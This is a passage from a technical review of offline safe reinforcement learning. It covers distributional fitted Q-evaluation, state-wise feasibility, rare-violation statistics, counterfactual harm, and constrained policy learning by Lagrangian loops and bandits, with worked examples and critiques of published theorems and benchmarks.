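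*Distributional FQE* keeps the original state but fits a probability distribution of the total cost for each state and action, whereas ordinary FQE fits only the mean. As in ordinary FQE, the total is the cost of the current step plus the total from the next state, so the target is the next state's distribution shifted up by the recorded cost. With a discount, we first multiply the next total by γ.

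*Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) estimates the full distribution of episode totals with *fitted likelihood estimation*. For episodes of fixed length, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it uses the distribution fitted for the following step to generate sample totals, then searches its function class for the distribution that makes those samples most likely. The experiments used diffusion models and mixtures of bell curves.

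Ordinary FQE is a special case of this procedure. If every distribution is normal with the same fixed width, the most likely curve is the one whose centre minimises the squared error, as in FQE. We can't get a violation probability by drawing a normal curve around FQE's estimate, because the result depends on the width we choose. For the erratic policy, the curve is centred at 1, and a standard deviation of 1 puts the chance of exceeding a budget of 5 at 0.003 per cent, while a standard deviation of 10 puts it at 34 per cent. Fitting the width doesn't help, because the true standard deviation is about 10, which gives the 34 per cent figure. The correct answer is 1 per cent, which a mixture of two narrow curves, one at 0 and one at 100, can represent.

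Other methods fit quantiles, the values below which given shares of episodes fall. A coarse set of quantiles can miss a rare disaster. If we fit twenty evenly spaced quantiles for the erratic policy, the highest is the 97.5 per cent quantile, and all twenty are 0. The estimated mean and CVaR are then also 0, so this method does worse than ordinary FQE. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, fit a continuous quantile function with a neural network, so an evaluator can read off the 99.5 per cent quantile as easily as the median. They report that their method needs no larger a sample to estimate the whole distribution than conventional methods need to estimate a single policy value, and that it estimates that value more precisely.

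*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out general principles for extending FQE in this way. It analyses the convergence of several such methods, including for problems too large to store values in a table, and reports better results than competing methods on simulated control problems and Atari games.

From a fitted distribution, we can calculate the mean, the violation probability for any budget and CVaR without further regressions. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same approach for problems with a single decision. It proves that for a broad class of risk measures, the error shrinks with more data at the same rate as for the mean, although the accuracy can still differ. If we estimate the erratic policy's accident frequency at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, we get a CVaR of 10 instead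 of 20.

### States from which harm is unavoidable

Some rules apply at every moment, so good hours can't make up for a bad one. In the ventilator study, Yousuf and colleagues defined the reward for safe ranges as the weighted share of measurements within those ranges. With their weights, an hour with dangerous blood pH but everything else in range still scored 0.83 out of 1.

*State-wise safety* replaces the sum over an episode with its worst moment. Let h(s) be positive if state s breaks the rule, and zero or negative if it doesn't. If chance plays no role, the worst violation from s onwards is

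worst(s) = max(h(s), worst(s′)).

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a state *feasible* if some policy can satisfy the constraint at every step from then on. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall on a narrow road has not hit anything yet, but its state is infeasible because it can no longer stop in time.

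Feasibility depends on the best available policy, so the calculation takes a minimum over next actions, as FQI does for costs. A car may be in a feasible state because braking would keep it safe, even though the policy we want to evaluate accelerates. To evaluate a given policy when chance plays a role, we can estimate the probability that it ever breaks the rule and require that probability to be zero. Ordinary FQE can estimate it by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and ending the episode there.

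Learning feasibility from a log usually involves a discount, which can blur the boundary. Keswani and colleagues use the update

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′)),

where V(s′) is the lowest Q among the next actions that the data support. They set h to −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. If a crash is unavoidable in n steps, the resulting value is 26γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.9 this is positive up to n = 30 and negative from n = 31, so a crash 31 steps away counts as avoidable. At γ = 0.99 the boundary moves to about 324 steps. Chance adds another problem, because the regression averages over next states. An action with a 3 per cent chance of an immediate crash, and lasting safety otherwise, gets about 0.03 × 25 − 0.97 = −0.22 and counts as safe.

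Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the discount by learning a sequence of shrinking sets. The first set contains all states that currently obey the rule. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the previous set, so its members can stay safe for one more step. They label a logged transition 1 if it obeyed the rule and ended inside the previous set, and 0 otherwise, then train a classifier on these labels, which don't shrink as the horizon grows.

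They checked the result on a simulated car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve with conventional numerical methods. Their safe set overlapped 99.3 per cent with the numerical one, against 94.5 per cent for FISOR, an earlier method with a discounted update. However, their method classified 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while FISOR made no errors of that kind but classified 5.5 per cent of the safe states as unsafe. If the limit allows no violations, FISOR may be the better choice despite its lower overlap.

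Coverage matters here too. Wang and Zhang generally keep a state only if they estimate that at least 10% of the behaviour policy's actions there continue safely, or if the log contains a long enough safe continuation. Their rule may therefore not count an escape that drivers seldom used.

Neither paper's main benchmark tests show state-wise safety. Both score a policy by its average cost per episode, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. Their method stayed within the average limit on all 26 tasks, but on one driving task its average cost was 4.7 against a limit of 5, while a policy that never broke the rule would have had a cost of 0. Wang and Zhang's policies came closer to 0, averaging about 0.4 per episode on eight robot tasks and 0.3 on nine driving tasks.

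### What rarity costs

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that a policy violates its budget in fewer than one episode in 1,000. The most direct way to show this is to run the policy many times without a violation. If the true probability of a violation were 0.001, the chance of n episodes without one would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3,000. One violation would raise the number of episodes needed to about 4,700.

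Even a policy that meets the requirement may fail this test. If its true violation probability is 0.0005, half of what the regulator allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation. At 0.0001, the chance is 74 per cent.

Those 3,000 episodes have to come from the policy being evaluated. If the behaviour policy matches it throughout only one episode in ten, a direct count needs about 30,000 logged episodes. FQE sometimes needs fewer because it joins parts of different episodes. In the corridor example, it can estimate the chance of two bumps from episodes that contain only one bump each. Similarly, a disaster that requires three separate failures, each with a probability of one in ten, happens once in 1,000 episodes, but a few hundred episodes can give a reasonable estimate of each failure rate. This works only if the state captures everything that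 makes the failures occur together, which can't be confirmed from a log that never shows all three at once.

A log without harmful events, which careful data collection can produce, has no such parts to join. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The log then ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operators had not intervened.

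The PROCO paper tests this effect by removing all unsafe data from the logs of 17 simulated tasks. When FISOR was trained on the remaining data, its average cost exceeded the limit on all 17. PROCO gets the missing information from outside the log. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. PROCO checks this function against 100 unsafe transitions kept for the purpose, all of which the function should flag. It requests a new version if the function flags too many or too few safe transitions. PROCO also learns from the log how the robot moves, simulates where the robot could go next, and labels the simulated violations.

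With PROCO added, FISOR met the average limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, but its average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, since the higher reward came from unsafe policies. In the navigation tasks, where robot movements are harder to predict, longer simulations made the policies less safe. An evaluator could also use simulated violations for FQE, but the estimated cost would then depend on the simulator and the written cost function. The evaluator could not check whether either was wrong about crashes by collecting more clean logs.

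### Average cost and violation probability in one study

Haroon and Fleming separate these two measures by calling an episode unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget and a policy safe if its expected cost is within the budget. Their method, certified safety curation, provides a certificate that limits the share of unsafe episodes in a training set. It learns from pairs of short clips in which a labeller has marked the safer one, so it doesn't need a recorded cost for every step. It then gives every state a safety score and ranks episodes by their average score. The labeller also marks whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes went over budget.

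Those 200 answers determine how far down the ranking the selection may go. The test starts with the top 15 per cent of the log, which contains about 30 of the labelled episodes. This selection passes if four or fewer of those 30 are unsafe, because there would be at most a 10 per cent chance of finding so few if more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe. The method then tries larger selections, stops at the first failure, and keeps the largest that passed. If the first selection fails, it issues no certificate. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the labelling 2,000 times in each of many settings, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8 per cent, below the permitted 10.

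Training a policy to imitate mostly or even entirely safe episodes doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. In a simulated swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained to imitate them averaged a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. On three of twenty tasks, policies that imitated only safe episodes also went over budget on average. This is partly because the safety labels have a sharp cut-off, so an episode that costs 25 counts as safe but one that costs 26 does not. If a policy imitates many episodes just under the budget, small errors can push it over.

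Haroon and Fleming therefore also ran the finished policies in the simulator. The measured average cost was within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, and they could certify that the expected cost was within budget on 10. They pooled the episodes from all 15 tasks and arrived at 0.224 for the violation probability, compared with 0.627 for policies that imitated the entire log. So the policies met the average limit on most tasks, but may still have gone over budget in more than a fifth of all episodes. The pooled figure is itself an average, so it could combine a very high rate on the swimming task with low rates elsewhere. The labels also came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the study doesn't show how well people would judge the clips.

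### Harm to individuals

Neither the violation probability nor CVaR shows whether a policy made a particular person worse off. Under the hospital's current dosing rule, 70 of 100 patients recover, and under the high-dose rule 80 do. These recovery rates would be the same whether the high dose helps ten more patients recover and harms nobody, or helps 30 more recover but fails 20 who would have recovered under the current rule.

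*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as an outcome worse than the one the same person would have had under a reference action. Its opening example has four patients and two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

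We never see both outcomes for the same patient, so even a perfect randomised trial can't measure the harm rate without a further assumption. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes among patients in the same state. Suppose surgery is better by 1 point on average, and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery then harms 36 per cent of patients if ρ = 0, 13 per cent if ρ = 0.9, and none if ρ = 1. We can't determine ρ from the data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

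Their method estimates the harm rate for each state and action, subtracts a multiple of it from the recorded outcome, and then runs FQI. An evaluator could instead keep the harm rate in its own column and use FQE to add it up like any other cost.

The method was tested on records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months. The paper calls the dataset real-world, although the patients are synthetic. A policy trained only for the outcome scored 6.06 with a harm rate of 0.268. Policies trained with the harm penalty scored from 4.90 to 5.70, with harm rates from 0.065 to 0.130, depending on the size of the penalty and on ρ. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with a score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

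All of these harm rates are estimates that depend on the same kind of assumption as the training. The published harm rate of the outcome-only policy is the same for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1, although under the paper's formula it should normally change with ρ, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly the experiment tested that assumption. A hospital that doesn't want to assume a correlation can report the full range its averages allow, which for the high-dose rule is between 0 and 20 harmed patients per 100.

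## Can the estimates guide the training of a constrained policy?

FQE has so far served as a check on finished policies. Le and colleagues designed it for use during training, where its cost estimates determine how heavily to penalise the next policy for each kind of harm.

They treat the constrained problem as a game. One player chooses a policy π and wants a high score, and the other chooses the weights λ and wants a low one. The score is the Lagrangian, with one term per constraint:

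L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₘ(Jₘ(π) − dₘ)

If the policy exceeds a limit, the second player can lower the score by raising the weight on that cost. If the policy is within every limit, the second player gets the lowest score by setting every weight to zero, which leaves only the expected return. The policy that scores highest against the worst possible weights is therefore the best policy within the limits.

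The algorithm plays this game on logged data:

1. Start with the same weight on every cost.
2. Run FQI on the merged reward r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₘcₘ to learn a policy.
3. Run FQE on that policy, once for the reward and once for each cost.
4. Form a mixture that gives every policy so far an equal share, and average their estimates.
5. Average the weights used so far, learn a policy for these average weights with FQI, and evaluate it with FQE.
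6. Compare that policy's score under the average weights with the mixture's score under the harshest weights allowed. If the gap is at most ω, stop and return the mixture.
7. Otherwise, multiply each weight by exp(η × (estimated cost − limit)), using the estimates from step 3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to a fixed total B, and return to step 2.

One extra weight belongs to a dummy cost that is always zero, so the total weight on the real costs can fall below B. As printed, the exponent in the last step has a minus sign, which would lower the weight on a cost that is over its limit. The sign is almost certainly a misprint.

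Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) can work with a merged reward because the weights stay fixed while it runs, but the last step needs a separate estimate for each cost.

### Six rounds with four driving policies

The company with four driving policies and a collision limit of 0.10 could use this loop. Its fast policy, P1, has a reward of 10 and a collision probability of 0.30, while its slow policy, P3, has a reward of 5 and never collides. P1 has the highest weighted score when the weight on collisions is below 16.7, and P3 does when the weight is higher. Suppose that every estimate is exact, B is 30 and η is 1.

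| Round | Weight on collisions | Policy learned | Mixture's collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | P1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 16.5 | P1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 18.0 | P3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 17.2 | P3 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 16.5 | P1 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 18.0 | P3 | 0.15 |

The weight keeps crossing 16.7, and the loop learns P1 in about one round out of three, so the mixture approaches the best one for this limit, which uses P1 on a third of trips. After 100 rounds, the mixture uses P1 on 34 per cent of trips, with a reward of 6.70 and a collision probability of 0.102. The best policy for the average weight scores 6.72, and the mixture scores 6.64 under the harshest weight, 30, so the gap is 0.08. If the company stops here, its mixture will be slightly over the limit, even though every estimate was exact.

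The gap can be small even when the mixture exceeds its limits. If B were 15, the weight on collisions could never reach 16.7, and the loop would learn P1 in every round. The gap would still shrink towards zero, and the loop would return P1, which has a collision probability of 0.30. The company therefore has to check the estimated costs separately before it accepts the result.

Errors in FQE also affect the mixture directly. Suppose FQE estimates P1's collision probability as 0.20 when it is actually 0.30. The loop then learns P1 in half of the rounds, because a half-and-half mixture appears to meet the limit of 0.10 exactly. The mixture's true collision probability is 0.15. When reward and safety conflict, the loop pushes the estimated collision probability up to the limit, so even a small underestimate can put the true probability over it.

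### How much slack the guarantees leave

The gap shrinks (Theorem 4.1). Each policy is the best response to the weights of its own round, so on average the policies score at least as well as any single policy would against the average weights. The rule for changing the weights is *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average result approaches that of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. So neither player could gain much by switching to a different fixed choice.

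Let G be the largest possible cumulative cost. After T rounds, the gap is at most

2B ln(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBG².

More rounds reduce only the first term, so a small gap also needs a small η. With the η that the theorem recommends, reaching a gap of ω takes at most 16B²G² ln(m + 1)/ω² rounds. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints m, so it is four times as large for fifteen constraints as for one. But it is very loose. For B = 30, G = 1, one constraint and a gap of 0.1, it gives about a million rounds, whereas the driving example needed fewer than 100.

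Theorem 4.4 covers the whole procedure, including the errors of FQI and FQE. It assumes a function class that is Bellman complete for both, and data with good coverage for all policies, since the ones the loop will produce aren't known in advance. With enough data and passes, the mixture's return is then close to that of the best policy within the limits, and its costs exceed the limits by at most the FQE error plus some slack.

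The slack in the printed theorem is 2(R + BG + ω)/B, where R is the largest possible size of the main objective. This is always more than 2G, so the theorem allows a policy to exceed its limit by twice the largest cost that any policy could have. Lemma C.2 in the proof gives a much better slack of 2(R + ω)/B, which shrinks as B grows. The final theorem replaces R with the larger R + BG for no apparent benefit.

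Even the better version gives a loose guarantee. With R = 1 and B = 30, the slack is at least 0.067, so a limit of 0.10 is guaranteed only to within about 0.167, before any estimation error. Raising B to 300 cuts the slack to 0.0067 but multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by 100. The data required grows with the fourth power of R + BG, so for G = 1 it increases by a factor of about 8,900.

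### Frozen Lake

Le and colleagues first tested the algorithm on the 5,000 logged episodes from Frozen Lake, the 8 by 8 grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. According to the appendix, the logged policy chose its actions at random 95 per cent of the time and otherwise copied a trained agent. The limit of 0.1 on falls was about three quarters of the logged policy's cost.

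The gap closed quickly. In the simulator, the learned policies always met the limit, and they eventually did as well on the main objective as an agent trained there by trial and error without the constraint. The theorem can't explain this success, because the researchers set B to 30 and η to 50, and with those values it guarantees only that the gap will be no more than about 3,000.

Frozen Lake is an easy test of a safety constraint because safety and success mostly go together. A fall ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal, so rewarding the agent only for reaching the goal already gives it an incentive to avoid holes.

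### Car Racing

In the racing game, the two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane. Both conflict with speed, because a fast driver brakes often for bends and cuts corners. The log came from an agent trained only for speed, and each limit was 75 per cent of such an agent's braking or distance from the centre. Each state was a stack of three colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, which let the network detect motion.

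For the first few rounds, the mixture exceeded the braking limit. As the weights changed, it came within both limits and did about as well on the main objective as an agent trained online without constraints. It also did better than the logged driving on all three measures.

The researchers compared this with choosing weights by hand. They trained policies on a grid of fixed weights, using both FQI and an older method, least-squares policy iteration. About 10 per cent of these policies met both limits, and none of those came from least-squares policy iteration. Suitable fixed weights therefore existed, but finding them by hand gets harder with every added constraint. The loop searches systematically, using FQE to identify which limit the current policy breaks.

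The theorem gives little assurance here either. The researchers set B to 10, and a full lap earns up to 1,000 points before discounting. If the rewards entered the algorithm at that scale, the slack could be as large as 200 brakings, when the longest logged episode lasted only 469 steps. The evidence that the car met its limits comes from driving it in the simulator.

### Why the loop used FQE

The loop could use another evaluation method instead of FQE, but in the racing game, importance sampling and two doubly robust methods estimated the constraint costs much less accurately than FQE did. Le and colleagues explain why in an appendix.

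The evaluated policy always takes the same action in a given state, and almost no long logged episode matches its actions throughout, so importance sampling usually estimated its cost as zero. In this loop, that error would be dangerous because every policy would appear perfectly safe, and the weights on braking and lane position would fall instead of rising. The researchers made the policy slightly random to avoid this, but the estimates still had large errors.

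The doubly robust methods needed a model of the game. The team compressed each image to 32 numbers, then trained a recurrent network on a separate dataset to predict how those numbers would change. The network couldn't predict accurately more than a few steps ahead, which made the estimates inaccurate. The comparison therefore shows that FQE beat doubly robust methods that relied on a poor model. A doubly robust method that started from FQE's own Q-function might have done better.

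### The case against repeated evaluation

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to evaluating policies in every round. With one constraint, each round takes two runs of FQI and four of FQE. They argue that this is slow and that evaluation errors can build up exponentially over the rounds.

The complaint about computing time is fair. A hundred rounds take 600 runs, and with neural networks each run requires repeated training.

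The claim about exponential errors is weaker. The paper doesn't derive it, and Theorem 4.4 contains no such growth. Each FQE run starts from the logged data and doesn't use the Q-functions from earlier rounds. The mixture's estimated cost is an average over its policies, so its error is the average of their errors. If FQE underestimates every policy's collisions by 0.02, the mixture's estimate is also 0.02 too low, whether there are ten rounds or a thousand. More rounds give more chances for one estimate to be badly wrong, but the data needed to guard against this grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

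A persistent bias is more worrying than a growing one because more rounds don't correct it. There is evidence of such a bias in CAPS, the policy-switching method by several of the same researchers, where FQE's cost estimates were often too high. In this loop, overestimates would keep the weights high and make the policy needlessly conservative.

### A bandit over fixed weights

Chemingui and colleagues proposed an alternative, O3SRL, which keeps the game but allows only a few values of the weight. The main experiments used five, between 0 and 5. The algorithm treats the choice among them as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem where one repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result.

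In each round, O3SRL draws a weight λ at random from its current probabilities and gives every logged transition the reward

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

where κ is the cost limit. The term (1 − γ)κ spreads the limit over the steps, so the expected total of this reward is the Lagrangian score. The algorithm then improves the policy slightly, with ten small updates instead of a full training run. Finally, it changes the probability of the weight it drew according to how well the policy scored. A high score makes that weight less likely in future, since the second player wants low scores. O3SRL divides the score by the weight's probability first, so that weights it rarely draws still have enough influence.

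This update needs an estimate of the policy's score, which the paper calls Ṽ and defines as random but correct on average. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the experiments computed Ṽ. The appendix says only that the probabilities depend on the "observed performance of each arm". TD3+BC, the learning algorithm in the main experiments, trains a Q-function along with the policy, which would be an obvious source for the estimate.

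O3SRL removes the separate evaluation runs, but it still depends on Ṽ, which is an off-policy estimate whatever its source. Ṽ also has to reflect the policy's cost. Ten small updates barely change the policy, so high and low weights differ mainly in the size of the penalty. If Ṽ missed some collisions, high weights would seem to lower the score less than they do, and the second player would choose them too rarely.

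Ṽ is a merged score as well, so O3SRL finishes without a separate estimate of the policy's cost.

The guarantee also depends on estimation. The error bound for O3SRL includes the error of the underlying learning algorithm and a term for using a few weights instead of a continuous range. According to the proof, this term can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) divided by the number of weights, or 20 with γ = 0.99 and five weights. The cost limit in the main experiments was 5. The bound applies to an average over all rounds, but the experiments returned only the last policy, to save memory.

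Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, keep separate Q-functions for reward and cost and update both throughout training. When an update that would raise the reward conflicts with one that would reduce the cost, their method removes the conflicting part of each before combining them. Their bound on how far the policy exceeds its limit still includes the error of evaluating policies from logged data. This error affects all three approaches, although at different points in training.

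### Eight tasks with a cost limit of 5

Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on eight simulated tasks, in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot had to run down a corridor or follow a circle. Leaving the safe area or going too fast incurred a cost, and the limit of 5 per episode is strict for these tasks. They trained three policies per task from different random seeds and ran each for 20 episodes.

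O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. CAPS and FISOR, the next best, each did so on six. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, O3SRL had the highest reward on two tasks and came second or third on the other six. Training took about 20 minutes per policy on one graphics processor.

These are good results, but they don't test the objection to repeated evaluation. The nine methods did not include Le and colleagues' algorithm, and no experiment added FQE to O3SRL to see whether performance dropped. O3SRL may have done better because of its learning algorithm or its choice of weights.

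The averages can also hide unsafe policies. In the drone's corridor task, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across the three seeds. Since costs can't be negative, one policy's cost must have been about twice the limit and the other two policies' costs almost zero. Training with only one seed could have produced the unsafe policy. In a second set of seven tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six.

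### Settings that need a simulator

O3SRL's safety also depends on its settings. Capping the weight at 2 instead of 5 put the average cost over the limit on five of the eight tasks, and on the drone's circle task it reached 13 times the limit. The driving example failed in the same way with B = 15. The drone's corridor task also went over the limit when the five weights were spaced evenly instead of placed mostly near zero, and when the weight changed after every update or every 100 updates instead of every ten.

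The researchers could see these failures because they ran the policies in a simulator. A hospital with only its records could not see them or tell whether a cap of 5 was high enough for its patients. Chemingui and colleagues make a similar point against using one fixed weight, saying that choosing it would typically require trying out policies in the environment. The same applies to choosing the cap, the spacing and the number of updates.

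Their test of fixed weights suggests a simpler use for FQE. On the drone's circle task, they trained one policy for each of the five weights.

| Weight | Reward | Cost as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 | 18.18 |
| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 |
| Fourth | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Highest | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.49 | 0.23 |

With the fourth weight, the policy did almost as well as O3SRL. Someone without a simulator could train these five policies, estimate their rewards and costs with ten runs of FQE, and pick the fourth, provided the estimates were good enough to distinguish a cost of 2.47 times the limit from a cost of zero. The bandit helped more when the limit was 40, earning 0.65 within the limit, compared with 0.52 for the best fixed weight that met it.

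One clear advantage of leaving FQE out of training is that the policy has not been tuned to FQE's estimates. The loop of Le and colleagues adjusts the mixture until its estimated costs are acceptable, so those estimates are poor evidence that the true costs are acceptable. With either method, a hospital needs held-out records for its final FQE runs.
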